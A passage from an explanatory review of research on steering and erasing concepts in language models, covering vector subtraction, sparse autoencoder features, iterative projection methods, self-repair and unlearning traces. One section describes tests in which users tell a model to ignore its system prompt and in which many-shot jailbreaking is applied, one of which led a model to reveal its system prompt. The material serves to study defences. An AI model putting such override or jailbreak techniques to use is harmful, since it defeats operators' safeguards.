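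Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The difference of means was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, but it was poor at adding one, scoring 0.16 to 0.32, compared with 0.70 to 1.08 for prompting. A direction that is useful for detecting a concept therefore may not be useful for changing what the model writes.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly too, although Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later improved on that result in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched the autoencoder's features with concepts using forum posts that people had already tagged by subject, and chose a separate strength for each feature. The features then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the comparison with prompting can seem unfair, since the models were trained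 specifically to follow instructions.

### Suppressing concepts with trained vectors

The original AxBench only measures how well a method adds a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on AxBench, reversed the test in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They rewrote the instructions to elicit the target concept and gave points for its absence. This test is demanding because the instructions invite the concept, much as a request for a pet guide can be worded to invite mention of cats.

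They trained their vectors instead of averaging activations. The simpler training method adjusts a vector until adding it makes responses with the concept as likely as possible. Their new method, *reference-free preference steering* (RePS), also trains for removal. It takes out the vector's component by one-sided removal and trains the vector so that the model favors an ordinary response over one that contains the concept. In the test itself, they subtracted a multiple of the trained vector.

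The table compares both kinds of vector with a system prompt that told the model to avoid the concept. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 2.

| Model and layer | System prompt | Vector trained only to add | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.40 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.40 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.43 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
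| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.30 | 0.91 | 1.04 |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.26 | 0.94 | 1.03 |

The system prompt did best in every row. Training for removal helped only in the two larger models, where it closed at most about a third of the gap. Wu and colleagues did not subtract a plain difference-of-means vector. That vector did poorly at adding concepts, so it might well have done worse here too, but the published scores don't show whether it would have.

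The scores also don't measure how often the concept appeared. A response with full marks for fluency and relevance, and 1 out of 2 for avoiding the concept, gets 1.5. So does a response that avoids the concept perfectly but is only half relevant. An average near 1 is well short of clean removal, but it could reflect leftover concepts, damaged text or both.

In both Gemma 2 models, subtraction worked better at the earlier layer. The layer itself is a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the concepts. Each layer had a different list of concepts, but the system prompt scored almost the same on both lists.

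Panickssery and colleagues saw something similar in Llama 2. A vector built at layer 13 also worked at other layers, and was more effective at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the information about the behaviour, so changing it makes less difference.

### When the user wants the target back

Subtraction has one clear advantage over an instruction because a user can't tell the model to ignore it. Wu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules that a program can check, such as including a telephone number in the response. They tried to keep the model from doing what each rule described while the user told it to ignore the system prompt.

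| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt before the user's request | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| System prompt after the user's request | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Vector trained only to add | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| RePS vector | 0.87 | 0.73 |

The vectors now score far higher than the system prompts, reversing the earlier order. Wu and colleagues found that these attacks worked better on larger models. A model uses the same skill to obey a ban and to obey a user who cancels it. Subtraction doesn't depend on the model's obedience, because the software applies it regardless of the prompt.

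They also tried *many-shot jailbreaking* on the 12-billion-parameter model, filling the prompt with example conversations that broke the rule. As the number of examples grew, the vector held up much better than a system prompt placed at the start. It did about as well as one placed after the user's request, but that placement sometimes led the model to reveal the system prompt.

Under attack, the RePS vector scored 0.87 and 0.73, less than half of the maximum. The vectors resisted the attacks better than the instructions did but did not remove the targets completely.

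### Summaries with less of a topic

The most relevant measurements for keeping a concept out of a text, such as cats out of a pet guide, come from *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026). Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian subtracted plain difference-of-means vectors from models' activations while the models wrote summaries, which are free text but must still reflect the source article. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, such as topic or sentiment, and tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

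The next table shows average scores for the smallest Llama 3 model on news articles. The topic score reflects how much of the summary's vocabulary belongs to the topic. The sentiment score runs from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Method | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | −0.08 |
| Prompt discouraging the property | 0.13 | −0.30 |
| Vector subtracted once | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Vector subtracted twice | 0.02 | −0.55 |

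Subtracting the topic vector twice cut the topic score by about six sevenths, one of the largest reductions in these experiments, while the prompt had almost no effect. But the score depends on vocabulary, so a summary that described the topic in unusual words would score low too. The model was also very small, and small models follow instructions poorly. In larger models, Braun and colleagues found that prompts and vectors were about equally effective.

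The sentiment column shows the overshoot expected from the algebra of subtracting a constant. The unedited summaries were close to neutral. Subtracting positive sentiment made them gloomy, and subtracting more made them gloomier. A topic score can't fall below zero, but sentiment can go past neutral and become negative, so a user who wants less cheerfulness has to pick a strength that reduces it without making the text gloomy. That strength would differ from text to text.

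In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering summaries for sentiment changed their similarity to the human-written references little at strengths up to 1.5 in either direction, but reduced it beyond that. Strengths above 2 caused substantial damage across all the models, though larger models tolerated stronger vectors. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, and then repeated the same few words.

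Prompting had a negligible effect on quality, and combining it with a vector gave the strongest control. With a prompt, a moderate vector was enough. This fits the Llama 2 results for corrigibility and refusal, where a system prompt and subtraction together had a larger effect than either alone. Someone who cares more about the pet guide than the method should probably use both.

### Subtracting one feature of many

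In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also tried subtraction, on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They wanted the models to switch between reasoning strategies on request. One strategy was verification, in which the model checks a conclusion with a different method or a special case. They searched a sparse autoencoder for features that raise the logits of words typical of a strategy, such as "another" and "approach", then tested which features changed the model's behaviour.

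In a small additional experiment, they subtracted a verification feature at every step while R1-Llama-8B solved problems from a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Measure | Unedited | Feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per response | 13 | 9 |
| Length of reasoning, in tokens | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Problems solved | 46.7% | 43.3% |

More than two thirds of the verification remained. The drop in accuracy equals one problem in a set of 30, so it could easily be chance. Fang and colleagues take it as a sign that constant suppression may remove useful checks along with unnecessary ones, which is plausible but needs a larger test.

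Adding the feature looked much more successful, increasing verification in 76% of the tests on mathematics problems and 93% of those on science questions. But these tests counted any increase as a success. By that standard, the fall from 13 to 9 would also count as a successful removal. Much of the apparent gap comes from judging addition by whether the concept appears and removal by whether it is gone.

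So much verification may have remained because subtracting one feature leaves others that can produce the same behaviour. The search found 143 candidate features for five strategies in this model, and about 61% of them could steer its reasoning. When Fang and colleagues needed reliable control in another experiment, they kept three features for each strategy, because different features may work in different contexts.

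Subtracting every known feature for a concept might still leave some of it in place. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features for flattery, deception and bias, and changing them changed what the model wrote. This showed that the approach works on a commercial model as well as on small open ones.

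But the autoencoders left up to about a third of the variation in the activations unexplained, and Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete. Jørgensen and Hansen edit features using the method Templeton and colleagues introduced. They calculate the part of each activation that the autoencoder can't explain and add it back unchanged. This preserves everything else the model is doing, along with any trace of the target in the unexplained part.

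### Single choices and spread-out traits

Some targets depend on a choice at one or two tokens, while others, such as emotions, run through a whole text. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) used projection removal at the last layer to suppress happiness, sadness, anger and fear in eight models. At three times the normal strength, the edit removed 60% of the target emotion's words, but the judged emotion score fell by only 19 points, and more than half of the answers to unrelated requests changed substantially.

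Whether a model refuses depends mostly on how its response begins. A model usually refuses after opening with "I cannot" and helps after opening with "Here is", because each new token depends on the text so far. An edit that changes the first token can therefore change the rest of the response. At normal strength, Dang and Ngo's edit changed the model's most likely next token for 70–97% of harmful requests, depending on the model, but for only 5–15% of the prompts about emotions.

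Anger can appear throughout a text rather than depending on a single turning point. Suppose a page has ten places where anger could appear, and an edit removes it from each independently with a probability of 60%. On average, four angry passages remain, and the chance that none remain is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If the edit had to change only one choice, it would succeed 60% of the time. Readers need only a few angry sentences to recognise the mood, so removing most of the angry passages weakens the impression of anger much less.

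The remaining passages also influence what the model writes next. A furious second paragraph is a natural continuation of a furious first one, even if the edit has made some of the angriest words less likely.

Spread-out traits are also hard to remove by projection, because projection removes only as much of the direction as each activation contains. If a trait contributes a little to every token, the edit changes every token only a little. Tripling the edit triples each of these changes, but it also triples the change to unrelated text that has a component along the direction. Dang and Ngo show that when a trait has only a small component along every direction that spares ordinary text, no edit strength will remove it cleanly at the last layer.

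A direction can also capture only one way of expressing a trait. For anger, the edit most affected closing quotation marks, which often follow shouted dialogue. Suppressing these tokens moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration. The story was still angry, although someone counting angry exclamations would have seen an improvement.

The choice of layer makes this test harsher than most. An edit after the last layer can change which token the model picks, but it can't affect later tokens through attention, because attention uses the activations from before the edit. Subtraction in the middle of the model does affect later tokens through attention. Braun and colleagues used middle-to-late layers and shifted the sentiment of entire summaries. Sentiment is also a trait spread throughout a text, but their vectors pushed it towards its opposite, which is easier than removing it altogether.

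In the Llama 2 experiment, subtracting the refusal vector cut the probability of the refusing answer by 22 percentage points on multiple-choice questions but barely changed the ratings of open-ended replies.

Cats in a pet guide are a mixture of the two kinds. A chapter on cats may depend on one word in a heading, but a passing mention could appear in any paragraph about allergies, furniture or small flats. Panickssery and colleagues suggest applying a vector only at carefully chosen tokens, which might allow stronger steering before the text deteriorates. In the guide, this could mean subtracting heavily at headings and the openings of paragraphs, and lightly or not at all in between. That would work better against the chapter than against the passing mentions.

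## What can still be read inside the model

A model's activations may still represent cats even when the guide it writes never mentions them. It follows from the algebra that negative guidance and constant subtraction don't make the concept in a given text harder for a retrained probe to read. Projection removal and LEACE can hide a concept from every linear probe, but in experiments, more flexible probes can usually still recover much of it.

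### Words that still cluster by gender

Researchers first tested this on word embeddings, older systems that give every word one fixed list of numbers. Subtracting "she" from "he" gives a gender direction, and a word's component along it measures how strongly the embedding associates the word with men or women. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, set this component to zero for words such as "nurse", but not for words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They also made the neutral words equally close to both words in pairs like "he" and "she". This removed the bias as they measured it, by the component along the gender direction.

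Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the old gender associations could still be recovered from the edited words. They took the 500 words that had been most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women, and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the old associations for 99.9% of the words before the edit and 92.5% after it. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 such words and tested on 4,000 others was 98.3% accurate before the edit and 88.9% accurate after it, while guessing would give 50%.

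Information about gender survived because removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Likewise, "purr", "whiskers" and "litter" would probably stay close together after someone removed a cat direction from all three.

These tests used the words with the strongest associations, which are the easiest to sort, so a list of professions gives a fairer picture. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-leaning words among its neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender well but doesn't determine it.

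### Repeating the removal

If removing one direction isn't enough, a researcher can remove more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe does better than guessing.

Over 35 rounds on word embeddings, a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100% to 49.3%, and the words no longer formed gender clusters. Ten rounds were enough to lower it to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man" and "mother" minus "father", left it at 80.7%. The probes had evidently found traces of gender that the hand-picked directions missed.

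Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 probes on BERT's 768-dimensional representations of short biographies. This removed some of the other content, lowering the accuracy of predicting a person's profession from 80.9% to 75.2%.

At least for what linear probes can read, the number of rounds doesn't imply that gender spans dozens or hundreds of directions, though they took it as a sign that it does. According to the LEACE theorem, hiding a two-valued concept from such probes only requires its two classes to have equal means, and removing one direction can achieve that. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the neighbours of unrelated words less. INLP needs more rounds because a trained probe's direction usually isn't the difference of means, so the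 means still differ after each projection.

Both methods work on averages, so a concept can be hidden on average but still readable within a group. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender might be unreadable across all biographies but still readable among nurses, so they trained each probe on members of one randomly chosen profession. Similarly, an edit meant to remove cats could hide them across all kinds of text but not within pet guides.

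### One probe fails and another succeeds

After the 35 rounds, a small neural network still recovered gender from the word embeddings with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, since INLP only targets linear probes. But when they tried a support vector machine with a radial kernel, the type of nonlinear classifier Gonen and Goldberg had used, it did no better than chance. A researcher who had tried only that classifier would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

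*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) repeated the test with the same type of classifier and the same word data, and the classifier identified gender with 94.4% accuracy after INLP. Neither paper explains the disagreement, though it might come from different settings for how closely the classifier fits its training examples. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone, because a different probe might still find it.

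### Erasers that search for nonlinear traces

Iskander and colleagues extended INLP to nonlinear probes. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a small neural network to read the concept and moves every activation to roughly the nearest point where the network is undecided. If f(h) is the network's score for an activation h, positive when the concept seems present and negative when it seems absent, the edit is

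h − f(h) ∇f(h) / ‖∇f(h)‖²

The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For a linear probe, this direction is the same everywhere, and the formula reduces to ordinary projection removal. For a neural network, it varies between activations, so the edit can follow a curved boundary. The method then trains a new network on the edited activations and repeats the process.

The table shows how well new probes read gender afterwards. Chance is 50% for the words and about 54% for the biographies.

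| Method | Words, linear probe | Words, nonlinear probe | Biographies, nonlinear probe | Profession predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| INLP | 55.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 75.7% |
| IGBP | 56.6% | 69.9% | 69.7% | 78.8% |

IGBP removed far more gender information than INLP and did less damage to information about professions. Still, a new probe predicted gender correctly for seven out of ten biographies.

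Each round of IGBP stops one particular network from predicting the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, aimed for statistical independence between the edited activation and the concept. This is a stronger goal because, if the two are independent, no function of the activation can predict the concept better than guessing.

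The Obliviator method minimizes the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. To calculate it, we take pairs of smooth functions, one applied to the activation and one to the concept's label, measure how strongly each pair's outputs vary together, and add up the squares of those measurements. The quadratic probe from the earlier example with two kinds of cat text is one such function. For a suitable family of functions, the sum is zero only when the activation and the concept are independent.

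Obliviator trains a network to transform the activations so that this sum shrinks while a similar sum for the information worth keeping stays large. It then realigns the transformed activations to make that information easier to preserve, and repeats both steps. In tests on BERT, probes still scored 8 to 14 points above chance after the best earlier methods. After Obliviator, the most accurate of several nonlinear probes scored at about chance on all three datasets.

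How much other information was lost depended on the model and on what the researchers set the method to preserve. In BERT's representations of biographies, much of the information about professions was lost too. In those from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model, the loss was small if the method used the profession labels during training.

The independence result is exact only for unlimited data. With a finite sample, both the criterion and the probes can miss a small remaining dependence. Obliviator can also be hard to use on text because, as Avitan and colleagues note, its output may have a different number of dimensions from the original activation, so the next layer may not be able to accept it.

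### MANCE and the limits of its probe

MANCE, a method by Avitan and colleagues, keeps an activation's size the same and is designed to keep the activation realistic. Activations from real text probably occupy only a small part of the space of possible activations, and moving one in an arbitrary direction can damage everything else it represents. For each activation, MANCE finds the most similar activations from real text and computes the main directions in which they vary. It then moves the activation only along those directions, in small steps that make the concept harder for a neural network to read.

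The full version begins with LEACE. It then removes two directions along which activations with the concept have a different spread from those without it, and runs the small steps last. Avitan and colleagues tested it on activations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of a new nonlinear probe. The last column is for edits that lowered accuracy by at most five points on a second concept the researchers wanted to keep, such as profession.

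| Concept removed | Chance | After LEACE | After removing unequal spread too | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety of a response | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

The flattery results are a real example of the pattern in the cat texts, where the means are equal but the spread differs. In Mistral-7B, a nonlinear probe still detected flattery with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE. Removing the two directions in which the spread differed lowered this to 55.1%, exactly chance for that model. For gender, the probe's accuracy in the same model fell only from 85.1% to 81.5%, so the remaining trace had a more complicated form.

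With the same five-point limit, the probe scored an average of 9.4 points above chance after IGBP, 4.0 after Obliviator, and 0.0 after the full version of MANCE. The full version of MANCE brought the probe within half a point of chance in 34 of the 38 cases where it stayed within the limit, and Obliviator did so in 13 of 39.

These figures don't show that the concept was completely removed. For each edit, Avitan and colleagues picked the step at which the probe's accuracy on the test data was closest to chance, which makes every iterative method look somewhat better than it is. The probe used to test the result was also smaller than the one MANCE uses to find the concept, and was trained for fewer steps. Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements with one fixed kind of probe and claim no guarantee.

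In one row of their results, this probe missed information that was still present. Its accuracy for gender in Gemma-3-12B was 53.9% after LEACE, which is exactly chance, but 60.6% after the further step for unequal spread. That step is a projection, which can discard information but can't add any, so the gender information must have still been there after LEACE.

The combination of results for gender is suspicious too. On average, the full method brought the gender probe to chance while accuracy for professions fell by only 1.4 points. But gender and profession are strongly correlated in these biographies. If most nurses are women, a probe that can read "nurse" from an activation can guess "woman" and usually be right. An edit therefore can't hide gender completely and leave professions untouched, so a probe that first read the profession would probably have beaten chance. The same problem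 applies to cats, because a probe can infer a cat from activations that still represent litter trays and scratching posts.

### Reading a concept and using it

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Iskander and colleagues also compared a profession classifier's results for men and women, using activations from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. Before any edit, the rates at which it correctly identified a given profession typically differed by 19.3 points between men and women. INLP cut this gap to 10.7 points, so gender had much less influence on the classifier's decisions, but a nonlinear probe could still read gender with 81.3% accuracy.

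A language model has many nonlinear layers after the edit, so it is better equipped than a simple classifier to use any remaining trace of the concept. To test whether it does, researchers would have to put the edited activation back into the model, generate text, and check whether changing the remaining trace changes the text. The experiments with IGBP, Obliviator and MANCE measured probes and classifiers, not generated text, so they can't show whether removing the nonlinear trace would reduce mentions of cats in a guide more than projection removal does.

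### Self-repair

A model may also restore part of what an edit removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts. Later attention layers contributed more than usual to the right answer, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, lowered it less. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found similar compensation in several model families after disabling individual attention heads (units within an attention layer). The repair was incomplete and varied widely between prompts.

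Both studies disabled components of the network, so they don't establish that a model repairs a missing concept direction. When one attention head is disabled, others with similar functions can take over. Projection removes the direction whichever component wrote it, including these backups, so only later layers can restore it.

Later layers could do this without any special mechanism for repair. As the example with two feed-forward units showed, one layer can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means, which the next linear probe can read. Normalization can also contribute, because each layer rescales the activation before using it, so removing one part makes the rest larger. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the first number is the cat component, and the layer rescales everything to length 1. Rescaling normally gives (0.6, 0.8). With the cat component removed, it gives (0, 1),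 so the second number is a quarter larger. If that number represents a scratching post, the indirect evidence for a cat has become stronger. Rushing and Nanda found that this kind of rescaling accounts for part of the self-repair they measured.

A direct test would be to remove a concept's direction at one layer and train new probes at every later layer. If linear probes recovered the concept a few layers later, this would show that the model had made it linearly readable again.

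### Told not to think about aquariums

A model's activations can represent a concept that the user asked it to avoid, even when the concept doesn't appear in its text and nobody has edited the activations. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He asked Claude models to write out an unrelated sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something, such as aquariums, then compared the activations during the sentence with a vector for the word.

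The word's representation was above the baseline under both instructions, but stronger when the instruction was to think about the word. In the more capable models, it faded back to the baseline by the last layer, so the concept was present in the middle of the network without influencing the output.

This result concerns instructions, not subtraction, and the instruction itself contained the word "aquariums". Attention can carry information from that word to every later token, whatever the model is told to do with it, which may fully explain the faint trace. A user who wants the concept gone from the activations as well as the text therefore has a reason to keep the word out of the ordinary prompt, as both subtraction methods do.

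### States that no prompt produces

Even if constant steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations or subtracts one, defeated every probe, it would almost never leave the model in exactly the state it would be in after reading a text without cats. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that the probability that any prompt produces the same activation without the vector is zero.

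Intuitively, adding a random vector to one prompt's activation will almost certainly not produce another prompt's activation. There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so they produce finitely many activations in a continuous space.

A steering vector is computed from the same model's activations, so it isn't random. With a single contrast pair, the vector v might be the activation for one cat text minus the activation for one neutral text. Subtracting v from that cat text's activation then gives exactly the neutral text's activation. Mishra and colleagues therefore assume at least two prompts on each side.

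Their proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations are smooth enough that this function is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They therefore need only one set of weights where the distance isn't zero, and they construct one for each way that two prompts can differ. They also show that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

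The proof assumes exact arithmetic and weights that start from random values and go through a finite number of training steps. It also assumes that the feed-forward layers use smooth functions, which excludes some older designs. The prompts on each side must vary in length, and no position may hold the same token in all of them. Mishra and colleagues say this is true of all practical contrast sets, but chat formats usually begin every prompt with the same tokens. The proof as written doesn't cover those sets, though I see no reason why a shared opening would create exact matches.

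The proof also doesn't cover projection removal, which sets an activation's component along the concept direction to exactly zero. An unedited activation would have a zero component in that direction only by coincidence, so an exact match seems just as unlikely in this case.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small models. They subtracted a refusal vector on ten prompts and added an "evil" persona vector on ten. For each position in the prompt, a search algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary to find one that produced the given activation. It recovered the original prompts from unedited activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token. The result was the same in a model with weights rounded to four bits, a case the proof doesn't cover.

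Taking the closest token instead of an exact match usually recovered the original prompt. Steering had therefore moved the activations away from those of the original text, but not towards those of any other text. If the same holds for subtracting a cat direction, the steered activation for "Siamese" would still be closer to "Siamese" than to any other word, and someone with access to the activations could recover the word.

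So a model with the concept of cats subtracted is not in the same state as a model that has read a text without cats. The proof alone shows little about how much this matters, because it applies equally to a vector too short to change a single word of the output. The practical effect depends on how far the edited activation is from natural ones and how the later layers respond. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of near matches to future work.

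### Traces in the weights

Methods that edit the weights can also leave traces. Hong, Yu and colleagues presented ConceptVectors, a benchmark for checking this, at EMNLP 2025. In two open models, they located weight vectors that promote words related to a particular concept, and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. The methods mostly trained the models to activate the vectors less, which left the knowledge in place for an attacker to bring back. Damaging the vectors directly removed more of the knowledge and made it harder to recover.
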